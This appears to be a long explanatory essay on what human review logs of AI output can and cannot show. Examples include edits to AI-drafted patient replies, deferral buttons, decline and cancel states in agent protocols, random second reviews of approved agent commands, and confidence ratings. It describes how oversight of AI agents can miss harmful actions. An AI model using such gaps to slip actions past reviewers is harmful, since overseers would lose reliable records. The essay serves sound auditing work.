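Suppose a draft tells a patient to "Take 50 mg once a day". One doctor changes 50 to 5, which deletes a single character, so the edit distance is 1. Another leaves the dose alone and adds "Thank you for your message, Mr Johnson." and a space at the start, so the edit distance is 40. The distance for the courtesy is forty times the distance for an edit that cuts the dose to a tenth. Counting words doesn't help much, since the first doctor replaced one word and the second added seven.

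Some studies count the words the two texts share, which ignores word order. "Stop aspirin and continue warfarin" and "Stop warfarin and continue aspirin" share every word.

Edit distance and message length are common measures in research on AI-drafted replies, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*. Although they measure reasonably well how much typing a draft saves, they are a poor guide to how much was wrong with it.

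The same objection to a draft can also produce very different edits. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye surgeons in India answered 144 questions about cataract surgery, partly by revising drafts from a language model. One question was whether surgeons put a needle in the eye, and the draft began with a no. One doctor rewrote this to say that surgeons use needles for some steps. Another told the model to "remove the first sentence". Both rejected the same false statement, but the second edit looks like an attempt to shorten the answer.

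### Drafts that nobody changed

Reviewers may leave a draft unedited because they missed its errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* summarises a simulation that Biro and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and only one fixed all four. Three quarters of the physicians thought the drafts were safe to use.

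The errors were a misspelled drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination and two missed emergencies. One emergency was a possible blood clot, and the other was a dangerous complication of diabetes in a child, which the draft treated as a stomach bug. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 35% to 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited.

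The average physician sent about 40% of the four faulty drafts, or 1.6, without editing them. Even if she left all 14 sound drafts alone, about 10% of her unedited drafts would have been faulty, compared with 22% of all the drafts. She probably changed some of the sound ones, which would make the share higher. An unedited draft is therefore somewhat more likely to be correct than a draft chosen at random, but an auditor shouldn't assume it is correct.

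Editing a draft did not guarantee that the physician had caught the error either. At least 13 physicians missed each error and at most nine sent the draft unedited, so at least four must have changed something else and left the error in, and their records would look like those of careful reviewers.

This was a small simulation, and nobody knows whether real drafts contain serious errors as often. But the two missed emergencies illustrate a problem that also arises with AI-drafted clinical notes. *For the record*, a review of software that writes such notes, points out that omissions may be especially hard to catch because the reviewer has to notice what is missing.

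Reviewers also leave some statements unedited even though they disagree with them. The surgeons in Sharma and colleagues' study edited only 34 of the 144 drafts they could change directly. One surgeon would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but left in a draft's advice that they could do so after one week because it was "not completely wrong".

### Heavy editing of good drafts

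A large edit is just as hard to interpret. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a pilot at the University of California, Davis, where software listened to patients' visits and drafted the doctors' notes. The ear, nose and throat doctors changed a median of 34% of the words, about four times as much as the family doctors, yet they gave a perfect score to all 26 drafts they assessed. Only three such doctors took part, so the heavy editing may just reflect their personal habits, which an edit count can't separate from errors in the drafts. Across the pilot, individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words changed.

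Competent people also write different things. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compared AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written without seeing the drafts. The study comes from Dartmouth, whose partner hospital does not allow the models to draft live messages, so there were no real edits to count. Instead, a language model matched each draft to the clinician's reply sentence by sentence and estimated what the clinician would have to add and delete. The researchers turned these counts into an F1 score, in which precision is the share of the draft the clinician could keep and recall is the share of the clinician's own reply that the draft contained.

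The best models scored 0.25 to 0.26, which the researchers interpret as reducing editing by about a quarter. When they used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the score was 0.24. By this measure, an AI draft was about as close to a clinician's reply as a colleague's reply was, so a large difference between two texts is weak evidence that either is wrong.

Some of the differences did matter. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman with constant nausea who was taking a drug for acid reflux. The AI suggested that the medication might require a change of diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. Questions about symptoms appeared in only 2% of drafts from small models without special instructions, compared with 36% of clinicians' replies.

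Real edit records would show smaller differences than these, because a draft influences the person who reads it. In Sharma and colleagues' study, surgeons averaged 90 characters per answer when they wrote from scratch and 335 when they started from a draft. An edit record shows how much a reviewer changed the draft, which may be much less than the difference between the draft and what she would have written herself.

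### Why clinicians make changes

Studies of edited notes disagree somewhat about what clinicians change. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, sorted 713 edited passages from 200 notes at the University of California, Irvine. Tests and procedures featured in 40% of them, symptoms in 30% and medication in 27%, while only 3% involved empathy or politeness, which suggests that clinicians mostly correct medical facts. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) found that they mostly delete, merge and reorganise. Both findings can be true, because a doctor who shortens a rambling account of a headache has edited a passage about symptoms, even if every word was accurate.

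Guo and colleagues note that they can't tell from the text why anyone made a change, so the team interviewed 30 clinicians at the same institution for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Accuracy was one motive, but clinicians also added details that insurers require for billing and shortened notes that read like transcripts. One had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus" as legal protection. An auditor who saw only the two versions would probably conclude that the AI had been too confident about the diagnosis.

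In other cases, the reviewer has information that the AI lacked. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied 30,000 patient visits for which software from the company Abridge had drafted notes. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's input did not support. For example, a doctor might add a laboratory result that arrived after the visit. Counting such an edit as the AI's mistake would be unfair, and using it as a training example could teach a model to invent results.

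To analyse such notes, Jeong, Byun and colleagues split each one into "atomic edits", the smallest changes that stem from a single intention. Correcting a dose in three places is one edit, while correcting a dose and shortening the same sentence is two. Atomic edits are a much better unit than characters, but the record doesn't contain the doctor's intention, so the researchers had a language model infer it from the text.

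### Drafts that nobody used

A reviewer can also ignore the draft and write her own reply, and many systems record this poorly.

*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the first trials of AI-drafted replies, which Stanford ran in the summer of 2023. The 162 clinicians saw each draft with two buttons, "start with draft" and "start blank reply". On average, a clinician used the draft for 20% of the replies that had one. Clinicians who wrote many replies used drafts less often, so of all the replies that had a draft, only about one in seven used it.

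A click on "start blank reply" could mean that the draft was dangerous, that it was too long or that the clinician had not read it, and the software didn't record which. If the hospital searched for rejections to find bad drafts, it would find none, because neither button records a rejection.

A draft can also go unused without anyone finding fault with it, so it would be wrong to count every unused draft as a rejection. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that a New York health system generated drafts for all messages, including the 80% that received no reply.

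A physician who clicks "start with draft" may still reject the draft. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) reports that physicians in a Dutch hospital started from the draft in 529 of 919 replies, or 58%. But in 302 of those, the final message matched less than 10% of the draft by one measure of shared words. If those drafts count as discarded, physicians used the draft in only 25% of replies. A second measure found considerably more overlap in the same 302 messages, so the 25% is uncertain. The researchers suspect that some physicians clicked the wrong button. Others may have deleted the whole draft inside the editing box and started again, as Sharma and colleagues' surgeons did when they strongly disagreed with a draft.

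A hospital could fix much of this by keeping every draft and recording whether the clinician opened it and whether she sent it unchanged, edited it, replaced it or never replied. The software could fill in most of these fields automatically.

### Approved with edits

Stanford counted a draft as used once a clinician clicked "start with draft", whatever she did to it afterwards. That is a sensible measure of adoption, but it would be a bad measure of quality, because the surgeon who changed "no" to "yes" in the answer about needles would count as having used the draft.

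The online shop could make the same mistake. If its reviewer corrects the cut-off date from 1 September to 6 September and lets the command run, the log may record it as "approved with edits". A manager who adds up approvals would then count the agent's proposal as a success, even though the original command would have deleted the wrong carts. Suppose reviewers release 1,000 commands: 700 unchanged, 250 edited to suit the reviewer's preferences, and 50 edited to correct errors. The approval rate is 100%, although at least 5% of the agent's proposals were wrong.

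Counting every edit as a failure would overcorrect by putting the error rate at 30%. The shop needs to know which edits fixed an error, but the two versions of the command don't always show this.

### Storing a type and a severity

Reviewers could supply the missing information by labelling their edits. The Davis pilot gives a rough idea of the work involved. Physicians filled in a short form on some of their drafts, marking whether the AI had wrongly included something, left something out, made something up or shown bias. They then rated how much harm each error could do if left uncorrected, from 0 to 5. A note that mentioned the patient's ability to use a computer was rated 1, while one that wrongly told a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain was rated 4.

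Of 356 drafts, 19 contained an error rated 4 or 5. A hospital could not have found that number by counting changed words. If reviewers rated the severity of what they corrected, a corrected dose would rank far above a friendlier greeting. Recording the error type as well would show when a draft marked "approved with edits" had originally been wrong.

The form took a median of 38 seconds, which would have come to about 80 hours for all 7,545 notes in the pilot. Although the physicians had volunteered and the project team reminded them repeatedly, they completed only 57% of the assessments they had agreed to do. The burden would be relatively greater for short messages, since the surgeons in Sharma and colleagues' study spent only about 50 seconds on each draft they edited.

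Sharma and colleagues suggest requiring doctors to justify their edits, to keep them from relying too much on the AI. Like asking for reasons only after rejections, this could backfire, since a busy doctor could avoid writing a justification by leaving "one week" as it is. Asking for reasons on a random sample of all drafts would again be safer.

Reviewers also can't label errors they missed. Most of the physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation would have had nothing to report about the child with diabetes. Finding such errors takes a second reader or cases with planted errors.

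Software could try to label the edits instead, but the text alone may not show why the reviewer made them. In Guo and colleagues' study of 200 notes, eight trained people sorted edits by content and reached only moderate agreement (κ = 0.57), and content is easier to judge than motive.

A less demanding option is to have software detect changes to numbers, drug names and words such as "not", and ask the reviewer to choose one of three reasons: "the draft was wrong", "I had newer information" or "I prefer it this way". The doctor who changed 50 mg to 5 mg would make one extra click, and the one who thanked Mr Johnson would make none. Reviewers could still answer carelessly, as happened with hospital override menus, but here an auditor could compare each answer with the two versions of the text.

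## What does an option to escalate or defer record?

A reviewer can correct a draft only if she knows what it should say. Some systems let her escalate the case to someone else or defer it when she doesn't know or has no time to find out. Without these options she would have to approve or reject the draft anyway, and nobody could tell afterwards that she had been unsure.

But a single "not now" button can stand for very different things. Suppose the online shop's reviewer clicks it when the agent proposes to delete abandoned carts:

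| What she means | What should happen next |
|---|---|
| "I can't tell whether this is safe" | Someone with more expertise decides |
| "This isn't my responsibility" | The request goes to the person responsible |
| "I have no time" | The same request comes back later |
| "I need to know if these customers have open complaints" | Someone looks this up, and then she decides |
| Nothing, because she closed the window by accident | The request reappears at once |

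If the log records only "deferred", whatever the reason, an auditor can't tell whether the case was difficult or the reviewer was busy. The software can't respond appropriately either. Showing the request again tomorrow suits a reviewer who had no time, but one who isn't responsible for the database will defer it again.

### "Remind me next visit"

The alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease also had a deferral button, "Remind me next visit". The alert appeared when a doctor opened a patient's record and stayed until she accepted the advice, gave a reason for overriding it or deferred it. According to *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, the alert fired 1,243 times in a year-long trial, and doctors deferred it 182 times (14.6%). In 18 of those cases, the doctor deferred it again at the next visit, sometimes over several visits.

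Doctors had to give a reason for overriding the alert but not for deferring it. The researchers suggest that some doctors may have found the advice useful but had no time to act on it, while others may have deferred to avoid giving a reason. The record doesn't show how many doctors deferred for each reason. The low number of repeat deferrals also doesn't mean that doctors dealt with the other 164 cases at the next visit, since some patients may not have returned before the trial ended.

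Many doctors also postponed the decision by overriding the alert. Of the 742 overrides, 650 had the reason "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", "will review chart" or "will discuss with patient". A hospital that counted only clicks on "Remind me next visit" would miss most of the postponed decisions. Some doctors typed more specific comments, such as "Not PCP" (not the patient's primary care physician), "going to the ED" (emergency department) and "Never met him yet. This field is too early". These doctors had different reasons for not acting, but the log records them all as overrides.

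The software let doctors place an order and defer the alert at the same time, so a deferral doesn't show that the doctor did nothing. The researchers couldn't tell how often doctors did both.

The alert also let doctors escalate by ordering an electronic consultation with a kidney specialist. Doctors signed none of these orders in the 1,243 times the alert fired. The researchers think the start of a visit was a bad time to suggest a referral, so the lack of orders doesn't show that doctors were never unsure.

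### Declined, dismissed or timed out

Some agent software records a refusal differently from a request that nobody answered. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data, lets a tool ask the user for information in the middle of a task. The user's response can take three forms:

- accept, when she submits the information or agrees to continue
- decline, when she explicitly refuses
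- cancel, when she dismisses the request without choosing, for instance by pressing Escape

The protocol suggests offering an alternative after a refusal and, after a dismissal, asking again later. The Agent Client Protocol, which connects coding agents to text editors, uses the same three responses.

Suppose 40 of the agent's requests to the shop did not go ahead. If the log marks them all "not approved", an auditor may think reviewers objected to all 40. If it shows 8 refusals, 27 dismissals and 5 requests that ran out of time, the auditor knows reviewers explicitly objected to only eight. The shop should then find out why reviewers keep dismissing requests by closing the window.

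"Cancel" is still a broad category. In the Model Context Protocol, it also covers a browser that failed to load, in which case the user may never have seen the request. Under the July 2026 version of the protocol, a program that receives no response in time should cancel its request and stop waiting. A developer who logged both events as "cancelled" couldn't later distinguish a person who closed a window from a program that timed out. GDP Labs avoids this by using separate values for skipped and timed-out requests, but its standard fields don't include who skipped a request or why.

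Claude Code's monitoring data includes the source of each decision, for which Anthropic lists "user_reject" and "user_abort" as different values. An auditor can separate refusals from interruptions in this data only by checking that source.

When a request sends the user to a web page, for example to make a payment, both protocols treat "accept" as consent to open the page, so even an "accept" doesn't show that the user completed the payment.

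### Following a case to its end

Similarly, an escalation shows that a reviewer passed a case on, but not that anyone dealt with it. A doctor can choose "defer to pharmacist" without the pharmacist receiving a message, and the newspaper's post sat in Meta's queue for likely mistakes without anyone looking at it.

If a request is logged as "sent to database administrator", the shop should later add who took the case, when, what they decided and why, all under the original request's identifier. The shop could then see which doubts were justified. If the administrator approves nearly every command that one reviewer escalates, that reviewer may need clearer guidance or may be handling the hardest requests. A case that nobody has picked up needs its own status, so that an auditor doesn't mistake it for one that an expert has settled.

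### What escalated cases reveal about the rest

Even if the shop tracks every escalation to its outcome, it learns little about the commands that reviewers approved. Approved commands usually don't get the second opinion that escalated ones do, so a mistaken approval can go unnoticed unless it causes visible damage.

This is a form of what *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) describes in bail decisions, where a court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if the judge releases him. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives the example of a lender that learns whether applicants repay only if a loan officer approves them. In both examples, the decision determines which cases anyone can check, and the checked cases are not a random sample. In the shop, the reviewer's escalations determine which cases can be checked.

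Suppose the reviewer handles 1,000 commands, approving 950 and escalating 50. The administrator finds that 10 of the 50, or 20%, are harmful. The number of harmful commands among the 950 she approved could still be anything from 0 to 950. If she recognised every harmful command, it is 0. If she escalated commands at random, it is probably around 190, which is 20% of 950. She most likely did better than chance, but the log doesn't show by how much.

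A random second review narrows this down. Suppose another person checks a random 100 of the 950 approved commands and finds 2 harmful ones. The best estimate is that 2% of all the approved commands, or 19, were harmful. The 95% confidence interval runs from 3 to 64, which is wide but rules out 190. If the second review had found no harmful commands, the shop could be 95% confident that there were at most 26.

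The shop can also estimate how well escalation works. The reviewer escalated 10 of about 29 harmful commands, or about a third, but the true share could be from 14% to 77%. These figures assume that the second reviewer makes no mistakes. If she overlooks the same problems as the first, the shop will underestimate the harm. She also has to check a random sample of approvals, because results from the 100 most suspicious ones would not apply to the rest.

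A company that only wants to compare two approval screens may not need a second review. D'Amour explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues for comparing human decisions made with and without AI assistance, and the same logic works here. Suppose the company randomly assigns 10,000 commands to each screen, and reviewers escalate 100 harmful commands with the old screen and 150 with the new one. Random assignment gives each screen about the same number of harmful commands, so reviewers using the new screen let through about 50 fewer. The company still doesn't know how many they let through in total, and it would have to weigh this gain against any extra harmless commands that reviewers escalated with the new screen.

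### How laboratories monitor "atypical"

Laboratories that screen for cervical cancer have long kept statistics on how often their staff are unsure. In a Pap test, a cytotechnologist examines cells from the cervix under a microscope. She can report that the cells look normal, or that they show cancer or a squamous intraepithelial lesion (SIL), a change that can develop into cancer. If the cells look unusual but don't support a definite diagnosis, she can report "atypical squamous cells" (ASC).

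Reporting a slide as "atypical" works much like an escalation, because the US federal regulation *Laboratory Requirements* requires a supervisor to confirm every such slide, as well as those with definite abnormalities.

Laboratories then compare the two kinds of report:

ASC/SIL ratio = atypical cases / (SIL cases + cancers)

Henry and Roberson (2023) give the example of a laboratory that reports 4% of its cases as atypical and 3% as definitely abnormal, for a ratio of 1.3. In US data from 2021, the median ratio was 1.5 for conventional slides, 2.0 for ThinPrep and 1.8 for SurePath, the last two being newer ways of preparing slides.

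A high ratio suggests that staff use "atypical" too readily. The Belgian study *Evaluation of the Oncogenic Human Papillomavirus DNA Test with Liquid-Based Cytology* cites 3 as the recommended maximum. A low ratio may reflect confidence, or it may mean that staff dismiss doubtful cells as normal. *The Role of Monitoring Interpretive Rates, Concordance Between Cytotechnologist and Pathologist Interpretations* (Clary, Davey and colleagues, 2013) cites research in which cytotechnologists with ratios below 1.5 detected significantly fewer abnormalities than those with ratios above 3. The 1.5 threshold applies to individual cytotechnologists before a pathologist makes the final diagnosis, when ratios tend to be higher, so a laboratory with an overall ratio of 1.4 isn't necessarily missing disease.

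Laboratories compare the ratio of atypical results to definite abnormalities because the share of atypical results alone depends heavily on the patients. A clinic with many high-risk patients will have more of both, so dividing one by the other removes some, but not all, of that difference. At the laboratory studied in *ASC/SIL Ratio Benchmarks Should be Stratified by Human Papillomavirus Status* (2024), the ratio was 3.00 overall, but 2.24 for patients with human papillomavirus (HPV), the main cause of cervical cancer, and 8.19 for those without it. If that laboratory began to receive more HPV-negative patients, its ratio could exceed the benchmark without any change in how its staff read slides.

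The ratio can also look normal when staff miss many abnormalities. Suppose one cytotechnologist reports 200 atypical cases and 100 definite abnormalities. Another, with similar slides, pays attention to only half of them and reports 100 and 50. Both have a ratio of 2.0. Clary and colleagues warn that benchmarks can be falsely reassuring if nobody compares them with actual outcomes. In one trial they cite, several laboratories with ratios of 1.5 or less detected fewer than half of the more serious precancerous changes.

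The shop could divide each reviewer's escalations by her rejections in the same way, but the cytology benchmarks would not apply, so it would have to compare reviewers who handle similar requests. An unusual ratio would be a reason to look at a reviewer's cases, but it would not prove that she had made a mistake.

Checking whether the doubts are justified requires reviewing the cases again. *Evaluation of atypical squamous cells on conventional cytology smears* reports a second review of 74 slides from the less serious of the two atypical categories. Reviewers kept 49 in that category, reclassified 12 as normal and moved 13 to a more serious category, including one cancer. "Atypical" had thus covered both false alarms and missed disease, which the ratio alone could not have shown.

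US laboratories also check slides that nobody doubted. The regulation requires them to review at least 10% of the cases that staff read as negative, before reporting the results. If a patient is later found to have a serious precancerous change or cancer, the laboratory must also re-examine her normal slides from the previous five years, if it still has them. This re-examination can uncover old mistakes, but only in patients who are later diagnosed.

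The 10% sample must include randomly selected cases and cases from patients with a higher risk of cancer. Laboratories differ in whom they count as high-risk. In *Practice Patterns Regarding Quality Assurance Measures in Gynecologic Cytology* (2025), 78.5% of 492 laboratories included patients with an untreated abnormal result in the previous year, and 67.3% included those with a recent abnormal biopsy. A laboratory that includes more high-risk patients will probably find more missed disease than one that includes fewer, even if their staff are equally careful. To estimate the error rate among all negative results, a laboratory has to record why it selected each slide and analyse the random ones separately.

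## What does a confidence rating add to a decision?

Escalations record a reviewer's doubts only about the cases she escalates. If she also rates her confidence in every decision, the record can show her doubts about the cases she approves.

A form that asks "How confident are you?" must specify whether the reviewer should state how likely the command is to be harmful or how sure she is that her decision is right. Each answer can be converted into the other. "Approve, 90% sure" means roughly a 10% chance of harm, and "reject, 60% sure" means a 60% chance. But if the log contains only "approve, 10%" and nobody knows which question she answered, she may have thought the chance of harm was 10% or 90%.

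### Skill and caution

Signal detection theory separates a reviewer's skill from her caution. It assumes that she has a sense of how harmful each case is and rejects the case if that sense exceeds a threshold. Harmful cases usually seem worse to her than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap. She can therefore make mistakes because she can't tell the groups apart or because her threshold is in the wrong place.

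In the standard version of the theory, her sense of harm follows a bell curve in each group, and both curves have the same width. Her catch rate h and false-alarm rate f then determine her sensitivity d′ ("d prime") and her threshold c:

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

c = −½ [z(h) + z(f)]

The function z(p) gives the point on a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 below which a share p of the curve lies. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.69) is about 0.5 and z(0.31) is about −0.5. Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two groups, in standard deviations. The threshold c is measured from the midpoint between those centres, so a reviewer with a positive c needs stronger signs of harm before she rejects.

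Suppose three reviewers each judge 1,000 commands, half of them harmful:

| | Skilled | Guessing | Skilled but lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate (h) | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| False-alarm rate (f) | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Rejections in the log | 500 | 500 | 330 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Threshold (c) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The first two reviewers reject equally often, although the second is guessing. The third is as skilled as the first but catches no more harm than the second, and could match the first reviewer's results by rejecting more readily.

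The participants in Yan's study who decided on every action, treated as one person, have a d′ of about 1.8 and a c of about 0.7. They could tell overreach from necessary actions fairly well but tended to approve when in doubt. With the same d′ and a c of 0, they would have blocked about 82% of the overreach instead of 60%, and 18% of the necessary actions instead of 6%.

The formulas give no finite result if a reviewer catches every planted case, because z(1) is infinite. *Mistaking imagination for reality*, a psychology experiment, avoids this by adding half a case to the empty category. A reviewer who caught all 20 planted cases would be counted as missing half a case, and so as catching 20 out of 20.5.

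### From ratings to a curve

The 82% is only a prediction, since it depends on the bell curves. With ratings, an auditor can check what would have happened at other thresholds without assuming any particular curve.

Suppose the online shop's reviewer rates 1,000 commands from 1 ("certainly harmless") to 5 ("certainly harmful") and rejects those she rates 4 or 5. The shop later finds out that 100 of the commands were harmful:

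| Rating | Harmful commands | Harmless commands |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 18 |
| 4 | 25 | 72 |
| 3 | 20 | 135 |
| 2 | 15 | 270 |
| 1 | 10 | 405 |

Adding up the rows from the top gives the result of each possible rule:

| Rule | Catch rate (h) | False-alarm rate (f) |
|---|---|---|
| Reject only 5 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Reject 4 and above | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Reject 3 and above | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Reject 2 and above | 0.90 | 0.55 |

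On a graph with f along the bottom and h up the side, these four points form a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It starts in the bottom left corner, where she rejects nothing, climbs steeply through the first two points, then flattens towards the top right corner, where she rejects everything. If she were guessing, the points would lie along the diagonal between those corners.

The auditor would have only the second point from approvals and rejections. With the ratings, the auditor can also see that rejecting every 3 would have stopped 20 more harmful commands and blocked 135 more harmless ones. The shop can decide whether that would have been worth it. These figures assume that the reviewer would have given the same ratings under the new rule, which she might not have done if she knew that a 3 would block the command.

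The area under this curve is the AUC, the measure that Aaron and colleagues used for their rankings of alerts. With tied pairs counting as half, the AUC is about 0.81 for the five ratings but 0.73 for her approvals and rejections, because the latter produce many more ties.

As with escalations, the shop also has to check commands that she considered safe, because 25 of the harmful commands had a rating of 1 or 2.

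### A scale tied to action

Radiologists who read mammograms have long used a scale of this kind, called BI-RADS (Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System). The Hong Kong Health Bureau's *Management of Mammography Results* lists a likelihood of cancer and a recommended action for most categories. Category 3 means a likelihood of at most 2% and calls for a follow-up in six months. Category 4 means a likelihood of 2% to 95% and calls for a specialist to consider a biopsy. It is divided into 4A (up to 10%), 4B (up to 50%) and 4C. Category 5 means a likelihood of at least 95%.

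Because the categories are ordered, researchers can test a different threshold on old records. *Combined morphology and distribution features for risk stratification* examined 318 breast lesions with known outcomes, 191 of them cancers. If doctors had acted from category 4B upwards instead of 4A, they would have spared 42 patients with harmless lesions but missed 14 more cancers. In *Predictive value of ultrasound BIRADS in conjunction with cytological and histopathological outcomes*, the same change would have spared 27 of the 160 patients and missed three more cancers.

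So the stricter threshold spares three patients per missed cancer in one study and nine in the other. Neither looks like a good trade. *Disadvantages of using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (Halligan, Altman and Mallett, 2015) cites research in which women would accept 500 false alarms in mammography for one additional detected cancer. The women may not have been thinking of biopsies, but 500 is far more than three or nine.

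The link to action also makes BI-RADS an awkward measure of confidence. Category 0 means the radiologist needs more images, so it doesn't express a likelihood of cancer. Categories 1 and 2 both mean there is no evidence of cancer. Jiang and Metz (2010), in *BI-RADS Data Should Not Be Used to Estimate ROC Curves*, conclude that these data are an unreliable basis for ROC curves in screening, and would welcome a way to collect confidence ratings on a truly ordered scale without introducing bias.

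*Rating scales for observer performance studies* (Nishikawa, Jiang and Metz, 2010) compared BI-RADS categories with a nine-point rating scale. Eight radiologists read 300 screening mammograms, 66 of which showed cancer, and gave each suspicious lesion both a BI-RADS category and a rating from 1 to 9. Two radiologists used only BI-RADS categories 0, 1 and 2, three used the whole BI-RADS scale, and three used the higher categories sparingly. The two scales led to similar AUCs, but the estimates from the nine-point scale were substantially more precise.

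### Do people rate the way they decide?

Radiologists don't rate examinations from 0 to 100 in ordinary practice, so the ratings they give in a study may not reflect how they normally decide. Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *Binary and multi-category ratings in a laboratory observer performance study*, tested this with nine radiologists and 155 mammography examinations. Each radiologist decided whether to recall the woman for more tests and also rated the examination from 0 to 100. If the two methods agree, the yes-or-no decisions should produce a point on the curve drawn from the ratings. On average the point was close to the curve, with a gap of 1.6 percentage points in the catch rate, and only one radiologist's point was clearly off the curve.

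The agreement is reassuring, but both the ratings and the decisions came from a laboratory. *The "laboratory" effect* (2008) compared nine radiologists' laboratory decisions with the original clinical decisions on the same mammograms. The clinical decisions were significantly better and varied less from one radiologist to another. Ratings collected in a laboratory may therefore match the decisions made there and still misrepresent everyday work.

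The case against ratings is stronger when people have to search for something. Mallett, Halligan and colleagues (2014), in *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, had ten radiologists look for polyps in colon scans of 107 patients, with and without software that marks suspicious spots. The radiologists were supposed to rate every polyp from 25 to 100 and every irregularity that was probably not a polyp from 1 to 24. But they rated only what they believed were polyps, because a normal colon has too many irregularities to score. The researchers entered a zero for the rest, and zero became every radiologist's most common score.

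The resulting curves were sometimes misleading. Mallett and colleagues picked out five radiologists as examples. With the software, three found polyps in 13 to 22 percentage points more of the affected patients, with some extra false alarms, yet their AUC fell. Another found no more than before, yet had one of the largest increases in AUC. One radiologist had only two false alarms, with confidence ratings of 40 and 50, so the statistical software extrapolated most of the curve. Raising both ratings to 70, as if the radiologist had been surer of the mistakes, increased the AUC from 0.84 to 0.96.

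Halligan and colleagues prefer to count correct and incorrect decisions at the thresholds doctors use, and to weight missed disease more heavily than false alarms. The shop could do the same to compare two approval screens. It could also avoid the missing scores by asking for one rating per command instead of one per problem. But a reviewer who overlooks the wrong date in a command will still rate it as safe, whatever the rating scale.

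### One number, several meanings

People also use the same scale differently. Halligan and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists gave ten interpretations of "high confidence", including that the image quality was good and that the finding was familiar. Percentages have the same problem, though they look more exact. In *Can Radiologists Predict the Presence of Ductal Carcinoma In Situ* (Aminololama-Shakeri, Flowers and colleagues, 2017), ten breast specialists estimated the chance of invasive cancer in 250 suspicious cases. The best cut-off was 20% for the specialist who ranked the cases most accurately and 30% for the one who ranked them least accurately.

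When the researchers applied the same 2% cut-off to everyone, the average false-alarm rate for any kind of breast cancer was 59%, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points between specialists. An auditor who sorted all the specialists' cases by stated percentage would partly be sorting them by specialist. The same problem occurs with other scales and other raters. In *Evaluating observer agreement of scoring systems for foot integrity and footrot lesions*, one of three observers who scored photographs of sheep's feet gave high scores significantly more readily than the other two.

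Many people also use only part of a scale. They favour the ends, and when they answer in per cent they tend to choose round numbers, so they may use only about a dozen of the 101 possible values.

Each rating also takes time. Three extra seconds would add over a third to the eight that Yan's participants spent on each action.

### Does 80% mean 80%?

A reviewer is well calibrated if her percentages match what happens: of all the commands she rates as 80% likely to be harmful, 80% turn out to be harmful. The Brier score measures how far off her ratings are across N cases:

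Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability of harm she stated for case i, and oᵢ is 1 if the case was harmful and 0 if it wasn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose three reviewers rate the same ten commands, seven of which are harmful:

| Ratings | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 70% for every command | 0.21 |
| 95% for every command | 0.27 |
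| 90% for the seven harmful commands, 20% for the three harmless ones | 0.02 |

The first reviewer is perfectly calibrated, but her ratings don't help anyone find the harmful commands. Overconfidence counts against the second reviewer. The third is slightly too cautious in both directions, but her ratings are by far the most useful.

A reviewer can't improve her expected score by exaggerating. If she believes the chance of harm is q and writes p, her expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest, and so best, when p equals q. But a score can look good just because harm is rare. If 1% of commands are harmful, a reviewer who writes 0% every time scores 0.01, so the shop should compare her with someone who always writes the average rate.

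An organisation can also correct for a reviewer's habits. If only 70% of the commands she rates as 90% likely to be harmful turn out to be harmful, an auditor can read her 90% as 70%. Where nobody knows the true answers, *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (2023) adjusts an annotator's stated confidence according to how often other annotators agreed with her when she stated that level of confidence. This penalises anyone who is right when the others are wrong.

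In content moderation, there may be no single right answer to check a confidence rating against. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), on the severity of cyberbullying, notes that the majority's label is not a valid reference point for confidence when annotators disagree. If six of ten moderators would remove a post, "60%" may describe it very well, but the ideal rating would be 100% if ratings were checked against the majority's label. The paper also says it is unclear whether annotators' disagreement is a better guide to which comments a moderator should see than a model's own uncertainty.

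### Confidence when an AI agrees

AI assistance can make people more confident without making them much more accurate. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten radiology residents in Romania assessed 223 breasts, giving each a BI-RADS category and a confidence rating from 1 to 5. Four weeks later, the residents saw their earlier answers alongside an AI's assessment and could revise those answers.

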